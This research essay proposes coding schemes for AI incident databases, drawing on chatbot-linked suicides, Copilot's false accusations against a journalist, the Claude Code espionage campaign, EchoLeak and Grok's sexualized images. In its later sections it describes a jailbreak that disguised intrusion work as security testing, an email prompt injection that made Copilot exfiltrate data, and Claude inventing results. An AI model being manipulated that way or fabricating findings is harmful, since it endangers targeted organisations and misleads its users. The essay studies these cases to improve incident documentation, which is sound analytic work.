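The chatbot's role can be coded in at least four ways: it may have caused the death, encouraged it, failed to interrupt a crisis, or simply been something the person used. Under the AIID's but-for test, coders judge whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. The test is little help with a suicide such as Setzer's, because nobody can observe what he would have done without the app.

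The evidence supports a more modest set of codes:

- **Present:** established, since he used the app for months.
- **Encouraged:** alleged by his mother.
- **Failed to interrupt:** alleged, through the claim about missing safeguards.
- **Caused:** unresolved.

Even deciding whether a chatbot "encouraged" a user's death takes interpretation. One story in the AIID record reports that the chatbot told the user to "come home to me as soon as possible" in their last exchange. A coder could read this as encouragement to die or as a line from a fictional romance. The earlier messages might help the coder decide, but a short news quotation leaves them out.

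The MIT codes on the same record list "AI" as the responsible entity. By the field's definition, this means only that the sources present AI as the main cause, but someone who downloads the data without the definitions will probably read it as a finding that AI was the main cause. The record also codes the intent as "unintentional". One could argue that the company intended users to become attached but did not intend any user's death, and a single intent field cannot record both.

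The OECD has described a chatbot's role in the same death in two different ways. Its *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024) states that the chatbot "directly contributed" to the suicide. Four weeks later, *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) states that the chatbot's use "indirectly caused" harm. The case counts as an incident either way, because the OECD accepts both direct and indirect harm. But researchers should not use this wording to compare how strongly AI contributed to different deaths.

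The AIID lists Character.AI and its two founders as developers but leaves the deployer field blank. Character.AI ran the app, so it belongs in both fields. Google, a defendant that joined the settlement, is not listed in either.

### Recording a user's vulnerability

The record for Incident 826 has no separate field for a user's age, health or circumstances. The AI Incident Database's record of another Character.AI case describes the user as a 17-year-old autistic boy whose behavior and mood allegedly declined over six months. These details are relevant, but researchers can't count them reliably in free text. A field labeled "prior vulnerability" would make them countable, but readers might then take the boy's autism as the explanation for his alleged decline.

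Coders can reduce this risk by recording what was known, who knew it and when. Setzer's age is established. Under his mother's account, his decline began after he started using the app, so coders should not record it as a prior condition. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the OpenAI cases argue that chatbots can worsen existing mental illness and contribute to new illness. A coder can't tell these apart without knowing the order of events.

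The field should also cover what the company knew or could have known. According to the AIID's notes on the second case, Character.AI raised its app rating from 12+ to 17+ in July 2024, after Setzer's death. He was 14, so he seems to have been within the age range for which the company offered the app. His case shows why a vulnerability code should never automatically lower the code for the chatbot's role. A user's condition may make it more likely that the death would have happened anyway, but it may also be why safeguards were needed.

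### Dependency in the Carnegie Mellon study

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, provide the best evidence so far that coders can identify dependency consistently. They sorted 695 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC into 12 kinds of failure between people and AI systems. One kind, which they illustrate with Setzer's death, is "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", in which users come to rely on a system for emotional support, judgment or tasks they used to manage themselves. They found dependency in 54 incidents, 49 of them at low autonomy, where the user was involved at each step.

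That is 91% of the dependency cases, compared with 65% of all incidents in the study. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because public reports are not a representative sample. But they point out that emotional dependency can develop through repeated conversation alone, even if the system has no autonomy. If a database used autonomy as a rough guide to danger, these deaths would therefore get too little attention.

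Two coders independently read 139 of the incidents, and their kappa for this category was 0.81, which is high for a judgment that sounds so subjective. If dependency was as common in that sample as in the full set, each coder would have marked about 11 cases, and the two would have disagreed on about four. One more disagreement would lower the kappa to about 0.76, so the figure is encouraging but not very precise.

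It also does not show that the published sources were right. The category is broad enough to include a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months, and whose hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his fatal trip. Relying on a car to steer and relying on a chatbot for affection call for different safeguards, so database maintainers should split the category before using it to count emotional dependency.

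### A scheme built from conversations

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues studied conversations instead of news stories. They collected posts from March 2017 to March 2023 on the largest Reddit forum for Replika, a companion chatbot. After cleaning, they had 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, mostly screenshots with the users' comments.

Zhang and colleagues' first codebook listed outcomes such as emotional harm and financial loss. When two researchers tried it on 400 entries, they often disagreed, and the codebook did not cover manipulation or infidelity. The team rebuilt it around what the chatbot did, which coders can see directly in an excerpt. The revised codebook has 13 behaviors in six categories.

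| Category | Share of harmful behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual advances after the user refuses |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing a user's worry about a bullied daughter |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Claiming not to feel like an AI anymore |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Responding cheerfully to suicidal thoughts |
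| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it secretly watches the user |

The two researchers reached a kappa above 0.67 in every category on a fresh set of 400 entries. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o code most of the data. Its agreement with the human codes was 0.66 on a random sample of 2,000 entries. The human coders found harmful behavior in 454 of these entries (23%), compared with 29% in the full dataset. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the model probably has a lower threshold for harm than the researchers do. The shares in the table are best treated as approximate.

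Posted screenshots also don't represent ordinary use, because people post what surprises, amuses or upsets them, and someone in a crisis may post nothing. Self-harm and suicide made up only 2.9% of the harmful behavior, but that figure is weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

The scheme's most useful addition for incident databases may be "relational harm", Zhang and colleagues' term for damage to a person's relationships or to the ability to form and keep them. Setzer's reported isolation from family and friends fits this description, but the MIT tracker has no such category, so coders would have to record the isolation as psychological harm. The evidence for relational harm is still limited. Some Replika users reported hiding an AI romance from a human partner, but Zhang and colleagues did not study what happened to users afterward.

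### Roles for the chatbot

Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behavior and whether the chatbot took a direct part in it.

| | Chatbot takes a direct part | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator | Enabler |

A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a perpetrator, and one that raises drug use and makes it sound appealing is an instigator. If the user brings up a harmful plan, a chatbot that helps with it is a facilitator, and one that approves or doesn't object is an enabler.

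These roles are hard to code from a news report, because the coder has to know who raised the subject first. In the OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026), which appears to concern Setzer, the chatbot's encouragement follows the boy's "confession of suicidal thoughts", which would make the chatbot an enabler. But in one story in the AIID record, the chatbot presses him about those thoughts, which could be a reasonable check on his safety or a return to a subject he had dropped. His mother alleges that the chatbots started the sexual conversations, which would make them perpetrators. One incident can therefore involve several roles, so coders should assign a role to each behavior separately.

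In the Raine allegations, the chatbot also has more than one role. Assisting a suicide plan is facilitation, while validating it or failing to end the conversation is enabling. "Enabler" is too broad here because it covers both praising a plan and missing a warning sign, which need different fixes.

Whether a coder treats the chatbot as the instigator can also depend on where the coder starts reading. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father, is suing OpenAI over his 15-year-old son's death. According to The San Francisco Focal, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas unprompted, and that the boy asked it in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself. A coder who starts with that question rather than the philosophy would classify ChatGPT as an enabler instead of an instigator.

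News reports usually contain enough information to code the role a chatbot allegedly played in the harm. To confirm that role, a coder needs the surrounding conversation, because even a genuine excerpt may omit important messages. The scheme should allow "unknown" as an answer for who started the harmful exchange. Plain verbs such as "encouraged" and "assisted" would also be better than "perpetrator", which sounds like a verdict.

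### The risk of implying a single cause

Suicide usually has many causes, and readers of a database entry that links a death to one product may conclude that the product caused it. Recent chatbot use is very weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death, because so many people use chatbots. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly the world average, about 63,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Incident databases also don't collect cases in which a chatbot helped someone through a crisis, so they can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the overall risk.

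Recording disputed cases with the uncertainty marked is better than leaving them all out. The Setzer lawsuit ended in a settlement, so a database that waited for a court finding might never include it. Editors can mark the uncertainty by using words such as "alleged" and by grading the chatbot's causal role.

The word "alleged" alone doesn't show which part of a story is in doubt, because the AIID routinely puts it before the named parties. Editors should separately grade whether the chatbot produced certain messages, whether those messages contributed to the death, and whether the company is legally responsible. Chat logs may answer the first question and leave the others open. Editors should raise a grade only when new evidence or a ruling addresses that question, and a settlement is neither.

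## Verifying what a chatbot said in the Copilot defamation case

Before coders can judge whether a chatbot's words harmed someone, they need good evidence that the chatbot produced those words. This evidence can be hard to get because the chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later. A German journalist faced this problem in 2024, when Microsoft's chatbot Copilot said he had committed crimes that he had reported on.

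### What Copilot said about Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on trials in the Tübingen area. The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) reports that when he asked Copilot about himself, it described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on widows. Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot also gave out his address and phone number.

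Copilot probably linked Bernklau to these crimes because his name appeared next to them in his own articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the mix-up to the statistical way language models work. Bernklau's own account fits this explanation. In a German television report, transcribed by the video translation company alugha, he reads out one answer about a 54-year-old charged with abuse and another about a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. Copilot had apparently attached his name to at least two different defendants. He also told The Register that when he tried the name of a local judge, Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a case the judge had decided.

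Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations. The Bavarian data protection office then contacted Microsoft and the accusations disappeared, but they returned three days later. Bernklau told The Register that the answers had been changing "daily, even hourly" for three months, and that Copilot now seemed to block his name completely. Microsoft replied that it had investigated and taken "appropriate and immediate action", but did not say what it had done.

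### What a coder could check afterwards

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* is based on three news reports. It does not give the prompt, the version of Copilot or the number of attempts. Its date, August 16, 2024, is probably too late. If the answers had already been changing for three months when The Register published its story that August, the first false answer must have appeared around May.

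The sources disagree on the prompt. In alugha's transcript, Bernklau enters only his name and place of residence, while heise reports that he asked who Martin Bernklau was. The two also word the answer differently, partly because both are English translations from German. Only heise's version includes the claim that the man confessed in court and was remorseful. A coder who needed the exact words would have to check the German broadcast or any copies Bernklau kept.

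The main claim, that Copilot made a false accusation, is still well supported. A public authority raised it with Microsoft, and Microsoft did not dispute it in its reply to The Register. A coder could reasonably treat the false accusation as established and its reported wording as approximate.

Nobody has reported how many other people saw the accusation, which matters because damage to a reputation depends on an audience. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes an American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT made a false claim about the radio host Mark Walters to a journalist. In Bernklau's case, until he went public, he was the only known reader of the original answers. He told The Register that he had hesitated for a long time because publicity would spread the slander.

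### Why an answer may not come back

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next piece of text and then, in most chatbots, picking one partly at random. An early pick can change everything after it. If the model continues "Martin Bernklau is a" with "journalist", the rest will probably be about his career, but if it picks "54-year-old", it may go on to describe a defendant.

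The system itself also changes. Microsoft told The Register that it continuously incorporates feedback and rolls out updates, and companies don't always announce such updates. Copilot also draws on Bing search results, so its answers can change when the web does. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes a later test in which Copilot drew on the television report and answered that an AI system had falsely labeled Bernklau a criminal. News coverage of the error had changed the answer, so anyone who repeated the question after reading about the case was running a different test.

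Two other causes are harder for an outsider to see. Some chatbots store facts from a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. Companies also give their chatbots hidden instructions and filter the output, and they can change the instructions or the filters overnight. According to heise, AI companies cannot remove a single false statement from a language model and can only filter or block data about the person. A filter could therefore plausibly explain the three quiet days, but so could a change in the search results.

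Copilot gave The Register's reporter different answers to the same query. It first listed articles that he had never written, then returned links to real ones when he repeated the query. He suspected that Copilot had searched the web only the second time. Random sampling could also explain the difference, and two runs are too few to tell.

### How much a failed rerun proves

Suppose a chatbot gives a certain false answer in a fraction *p* of runs, and that each run is independent. The chance that *n* reruns all miss it is:

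chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot gives an answer in 2% of runs, 50 reruns have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never producing it. It takes 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on how common the answer could still be after *n* clean runs. The bound is the rate *p* at which *n* clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

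| Clean reruns | Chance of missing a 2% answer | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | 36% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The approximation is rough for small numbers (3/10 is 30%, and the exact bound is 26%) but very close from about 50 runs on.

A rerun that doesn't reproduce a chatbot's reported answer rarely refutes the report. Suppose a coder thinks a report is 80% likely to be true, and that if it is true, the answer appears in 2% of runs. Fifty reruns without the answer should lower the coder's estimate only to about 59%. Reruns are much better at testing a claim that a chatbot usually gives a certain answer. If it gives that answer half the time, the chance of ten reruns all missing it is only about 1 in 1,000.

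All of this assumes the system has not changed. After an update, even 10,000 clean runs would mostly be evidence about the new version. In Bernklau's case, a clean test during the three quiet days would have been misleading about the weeks before, even though it was accurate for the days themselves.

A successful rerun is stronger evidence, since it shows that the system can produce the answer. But the tester has to use a neutral prompt. When Bernklau asked Copilot whether he was really a convicted father, it answered yes and expressed regret that someone with such a past had a family. His question already mentioned a conviction, so this reply is weaker evidence than his first result, which came from a prompt containing only his name and town.

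The number of attempts also matters for the original report, because an answer that appears on the first try suggests that the chatbot gives it more often than one that took 200 tries. But many people look themselves up and only those with shocking results go to the press, so one first-try error does not show that such errors are common. The same stories returned after three days, which is better evidence that this error was not a fluke.

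### Grades of output evidence

Because reruns settle so little, coders depend on what someone saved at the time. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped screenshot | The words of the alleged answer | Easy to fake, and may hide the prompt |
| Full transcript from the user | The prompts and earlier turns | The user can edit it or leave parts out |
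| Shared link on the company's site | A copy that the user can't easily alter | May omit stored memory and hidden instructions, and can disappear |
| Company logs produced in court | Potentially the time, model version and settings | The parties choose the logs, and the public may see only summaries |

A chatbot's public posts are nearly as strong as shared links as evidence of what it said. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a German association that found a false statement about its funding in a publicly accessible chat history on the social network X, where xAI's chatbot Grok has an account. Others could read the exact words in context, which was never possible with Bernklau's chat. According to the summary, a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI in September 2025.

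Company logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot produced, and they matter even more when an agent has taken actions that are missing from its final message. But they can still be misleading. In copyright cases against Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft turned over 8.2 million Copilot conversations. According to Microsoft, the publishers' own expert found that 59,545 of them, or about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*).

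These conversations were selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites, so they were not a random sample. Microsoft argues that this strengthens its case, since matches should have been more likely there. That is a fair argument about copying, but the 0.7% can't be treated as a rate for Copilot use in general. Logs also can't show whether an answer is true, so someone would still have to compare the accusations against Bernklau with the court records.

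### What a record should preserve

If Bernklau's record had included the following details, a coder could have checked much more:

- the exact prompt, in the original language
- all earlier turns in the conversation
- the product and model version, or "unknown" if the product did not display one
- the date and time of each answer, with the time zone
- account settings, including stored memory, language and location
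- any web sources the answer cited
- the number of attempts, including those that did not produce the answer

Few users will save all of this, so a database should not reject incomplete reports. The prompt, the time and the number of attempts are probably the most useful details, and a user can note them in under a minute. Editors should keep the full transcript out of public view if it contains personal details. Publishing Bernklau's transcript would have repeated his address and the accusations against him.

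Computer security has a more established format for reporting flaws. Paeth and colleagues point to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which catalogs reported vulnerabilities for verification and gives each one a standard identifier. The CVE Program inspired the AI Vulnerability Database, which collects vulnerabilities in AI systems. A flaw report on Copilot would describe the general fault, which is that it confuses people who write about or rule on crimes with those who commit them, and would list Bernklau and the judge as examples. The AIID instead starts from the harm to Bernklau and could add the judge's case as a variant.

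The flaw format would be more useful to an engineer and the incident format to someone studying harm, so linking the two would be better than choosing one. Either would need a field for how often the fault appears. Many software flaws recur whenever someone repeats the same steps, but a chatbot's may not, so "3 of 20 attempts" is much more informative than a yes or no for whether the fault is reproducible.

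### When AI use itself is in dispute

Bernklau knew that Copilot had produced the accusations. In other cases the text survives, but nobody can show that a chatbot wrote it, just as investigators may have a fake image without knowing which tool made it.

Court filings with invented citations are a common example. Sometimes the lawyer confirms using AI, and a coder can then record the AI's involvement as established. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) describes a New Mexico lawyer who said he had prepared a brief with help from ChatGPT. The state's highest court found that the brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist.

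*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on December 4, 2026, is harder. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write the section containing them, and the court did not determine where the citations came from. Axis Intelligence's LLM Production Incident Tracker still included the case among its 48 incidents. Its entry reported the denial correctly but listed generative AI as the system involved.

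If Newsroom America's account of the ruling is accurate, the tracker should have coded the system as "disputed" or left the case out of its totals. The lawyer's denial doesn't establish whether AI was involved, because it covers only writing. The lawyer could have made it truthfully even if the citations came from an AI search tool. They could also have come from someone else's brief.

An earlier Nebraska case shows why coders should not simply accept a denial. *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (Nebraska Public Media, 2026) reports that the same court called a brief in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal from March 2026, "potentially AI-generated". The headline drops "potentially", so a coder who relied on it would have recorded a firmer finding than the court made. The lawyer denied using AI, although 57 of the brief's 63 citations contained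 errors, and *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (News Channel Nebraska, 2026) reports that he was still denying it in April. Divorce.law, citing local news outlets, reports that he later reversed his denial. So many errors are much stronger evidence of AI use than two bad citations, but they still don't show which tool was used.

Legal AI Governance's entry for *Prososki v. Regan* handles the uncertainty better than the Axis tracker did. The "AI tool" field is marked "unspecified" and includes both the lawyer's denial and the other side's assertion that AI had produced the citations. Readers can see the dispute, but software can't easily filter for it. Two short fields would fix that. One would record whether AI involvement is established, disputed or unknown, and the other would record the basis, such as an admission, a court finding or company logs.

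A database can't avoid the question by coding only the harm. The OECD's *Judge Criticizes Lawyers for Filing AI-Generated, Error-Filled Legal Documents in Murder Case* (2025) classifies a faulty filing as an incident because it damaged the integrity of the legal system, but its generated rationale begins with the statement that the event "clearly involves" AI. Citations invented by a person would do the same damage, so a case without evidence of AI use does not belong in a count of AI incidents.

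## Telling misuse from malfunction in the Claude Code espionage campaign

Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November 2025 after finding the activity on its own service, so AI involvement is not in serious dispute. The cause is harder to code. The attackers intended harm, the model did work that Anthropic had trained it to refuse, and the attackers defeated a safeguard to get that work. A coder could defend "misuse", "malfunction" or "adversarial exploitation", but a scheme with one cause field allows only one of them.

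### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the activity, it banned the accounts it found and notified affected organizations and the authorities.

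The attackers built a framework that handed tasks to several copies of Claude Code and connected them to ordinary security tools. Claude scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack, and decided which data to take. To get past Claude's training, they used a jailbreak that disguised the work as legitimate security testing and hid its full purpose.

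Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and, in a shorter summary, that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The human share depends heavily on what one counts. In the two examples for which Anthropic gives times, Claude worked for hours and the operator for minutes, or about 3% to 5% of the combined time. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The estimate of tactical work presumably excludes that.

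Outsiders can check very little of this. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organizations check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company knows how often people had to intervene. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubts the 90% figure and describes a "hybrid model" under human direction.

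These are good reasons to mark the 80–90% figure as the company's own estimate. They matter less for coding the cause, because the critics mostly question how much Claude added, and few doubt that the attackers tricked it into helping.

The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists 34 reports on the campaign. Most of them probably rely on Anthropic's account, so they add little independent evidence, and some introduce errors. CyberScoop's opening sentence says the group breached at least 30 organizations, but that is the number it targeted. The database's description mentions the 30 targets but not that only a few intrusions succeeded. It dates the incident to November 13, when Anthropic disclosed the campaign, about two months after detecting it.

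### The false choice

The MIT risk codes that the AIID hosts allow only one subdomain per incident, but three could apply to the campaign, depending on how it is read. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers the misuse, "lack of capability or robustness" covers the malfunction, and "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers the exploitation. Hoffmann's six mechanisms of harm present the same problem because they also put misuse, AI failures and attacks on AI systems in separate categories.

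The choice of code matters because each code suggests a different remedy. "Misuse" suggests account checks and law enforcement, "malfunction" suggests better training, and "exploitation" suggests stronger defenses against jailbreaks. The campaign is evidence for all of these remedies.

A tie-breaking rule would make coders more consistent, but the totals for misuse and malfunction would depend on which rule was chosen. Suppose people intended harm in 60 of 100 incidents, a model broke its developer's rules in 50, and both happened in 30. The database would list 60 cases of misuse and 20 of malfunction if intent took priority, but 30 of misuse and 50 of malfunction if the model's behavior did.

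### Separate fields for intent, behavior and safeguards

Three fields would avoid the choice:

| Field | What the coder decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Human intent | Whether anyone meant to cause harm, and who | Intended, not intended, mixed, unknown |
| System behavior | Whether the system did what the company behind it said it should do | Within specification, outside it, no clear specification, unknown |
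| Safeguard outcome | What happened to each safeguard | Held, defeated, failed without an attack, absent, unknown |

Researchers can then derive the older labels. An incident involves misuse if someone used the system intending harm, malfunction if the system acted outside its specification, and adversarial exploitation if someone deliberately defeated a safeguard. One incident can have all three labels, as the espionage campaign does. Dividing the causes among several companies is a separate problem.

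The behavior field is the hardest to fill in. Coders should judge the event as a whole and enter "outside specification", because Anthropic trained Claude to avoid harmful behavior and Claude helped to break into companies and government agencies. One could argue that Claude didn't malfunction, because it may have done what Anthropic wanted given the information it had. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the company wants Claude to help security professionals. Coders should therefore also note that the model lacked context, which distinguishes this case from one in which a model recognized an attack and helped anyway.

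Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up results, including passwords that didn't work. This was also a malfunction, but it slowed the attackers down because they had to check everything. The field should therefore cover only behavior that contributed to the harm. Otherwise, a count of malfunctions would mix faults that helped an attack with faults that hindered it.

A coding scheme needs a separate entry for each safeguard. The jailbreak defeated Claude's trained refusals, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, after some intrusions had succeeded. Coding all the safeguards as "bypassed" would leave out the detection that ended the campaign.

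In most cases, coders will have to enter "unknown" for the outcome of safeguards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR) (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cataloged 487 events involving AI agents and found that the sources gave no such outcome for 390 of them, or 80%. Coders must keep "unknown" apart from "absent", because a safeguard may have existed even if a journalist didn't mention it.

### Two contrasting cases

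The codes for the campaign would be quite different from those for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, and for the sexualized images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced in early 2026. The table adds a row for realized harm, meaning harm a real party has suffered.

| Field | Claude Code campaign | EchoLeak | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human intent | Harm intended by the attackers | No harm intended by the researchers | Mixed |
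| System behavior | Outside specification | Outside specification | Permitted by the product, partly against stated policy |
| Safeguard outcome | Refusals defeated, monitoring worked late | Defeated in a test | Largely absent at first |
| Realized harm | Yes | None documented | Yes |

Researchers at the security startup Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers give Microsoft 365 Copilot instructions by emailing its user. The email carried a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads. Goldman (2025) explains in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot would follow the instructions, pull sensitive data out of internal files and hide where the instructions had come from. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and both companies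 waited for a complete fix before it became public that June.

Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. In the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA lists exploitation as "none". Kumar and colleagues therefore code EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realized, and they use a separate field to record how an event came to light. "None documented" is still the most accurate value for harm, because the flaw existed for at least five months and an attack designed to hide its source might leave victims with nothing to report.

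EchoLeak therefore counts as malfunction and exploitation, but not as misuse. The system revealed data it should have protected, and the researchers got past defenses Microsoft had put in several places, but they did so to get the flaw fixed. If a criminal had used the same email, only the intent and harm fields would change. The intent field also has to record whose intent it was, because that criminal would be an outsider, whereas the attackers in the Claude Code campaign were the users.

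A severity score cannot replace the harm field. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard scale for software flaws. That score describes what an attacker could do with the flaw. If coders treated it as a measure of damage, EchoLeak would rank above many cases in which people lost something.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

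Much of this did not require an elaborate jailbreak. X limited Grok's image creation to paying users on January 8 and announced further limits the following week. In a statement quoted by DW, X said it now prevented Grok's account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. X would have had little reason to add that block if Grok had already refused such requests. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private.

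The specification is harder to establish than in the other two cases, because X's stated policy conflicted with what its product did. Conger and colleagues quote a statement in which X said it continued to have "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Read literally, that policy ruled out the images of children and many of the edits of women, but the product made both on request. Coders should split the incident. The ban on child sexual exploitation is explicit, so the images of children were outside specification. "Unwanted sexual content" is vaguer, and X announced its block on edits into bikinis only that week, so "no clear specification" fits many of the edits of adults better. Coders should judge each part by what the company said and allowed at the time, so a rule X announced after the outcry can't make earlier permitted behavior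 a malfunction.

News reports can also describe a safeguard imprecisely. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports in its opening that the new block on photo edits applies only in places where such images are illegal. X's announcement, as quoted by DW, blocks the edits for all users and applies the geographic limit to generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear. A coder who read only the AP's opening would record a weaker safeguard than X announced.

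The reason the safeguards were missing is less clear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some of the support for this claim comes from press reports and lawsuits, so a coder should enter the motive as alleged, but can code the safeguards as "absent" whatever the motive was. The British MP Jess Asato is asking the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

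Users' intentions varied. Some probably wanted to humiliate the person in the photo, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The published totals don't separate these cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated that about three million of the images were sexualized, but it did not look at the prompts. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the figure therefore includes both edited photos of real people and images made from text alone. The generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless calls all three million "non-consensual".

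The group's estimate of 23,000 images of children rests on 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group's definition of sexualized images also includes people in swimwear, so the figure is not a count of images that meet a legal definition of abuse material. The harm is clear at either end of that range, but a coder should record the number as an estimate.

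In the MIT codes, the Grok case would probably fall under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", whose definition includes "creating humiliating or sexual imagery". That subdomain belongs to malicious use, so the record would attribute the incident to the users and omit what the product allowed.

### How often people intend the harm

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) let coders choose more than one cause for each of 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Two coders trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement by consensus. Li and colleagues do not report a kappa or any other measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how often the coders disagreed before those meetings.

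Their 14 failure modes fall into four categories:

| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6) |

Malicious use accounts for 40% of the incidents. The development and evaluation category, at 24%, is the closest match for malfunction. It includes 13 incidents of failed safety guardrails and 19 of weakness against adversarial prompting.

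The four totals add up to 540, which is 41 more than the number of incidents. If every incident received at least one code, at most 41 (8%) had causes in more than one category. That is surprisingly few for a scheme that allowed any number of causes. The reason may be that Li and colleagues asked for the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". A coder following that instruction could reasonably enter a deepfake scam as malicious use and never consider whether the image generator should have refused. Under this scheme, a coder could have given the Claude Code campaign both codes, but the wording encourages choosing only one.

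Missing information probably contributes too. Li and colleagues note that guardrail problems may be underreported because companies do not have to publish their test results. At least 166 of the 198 malicious-use incidents have neither of the two safeguard codes. Some of those tools may have had no safeguards, as in much of the Grok case, and in others a jailbreak may have gone unreported, but the data don't show which.

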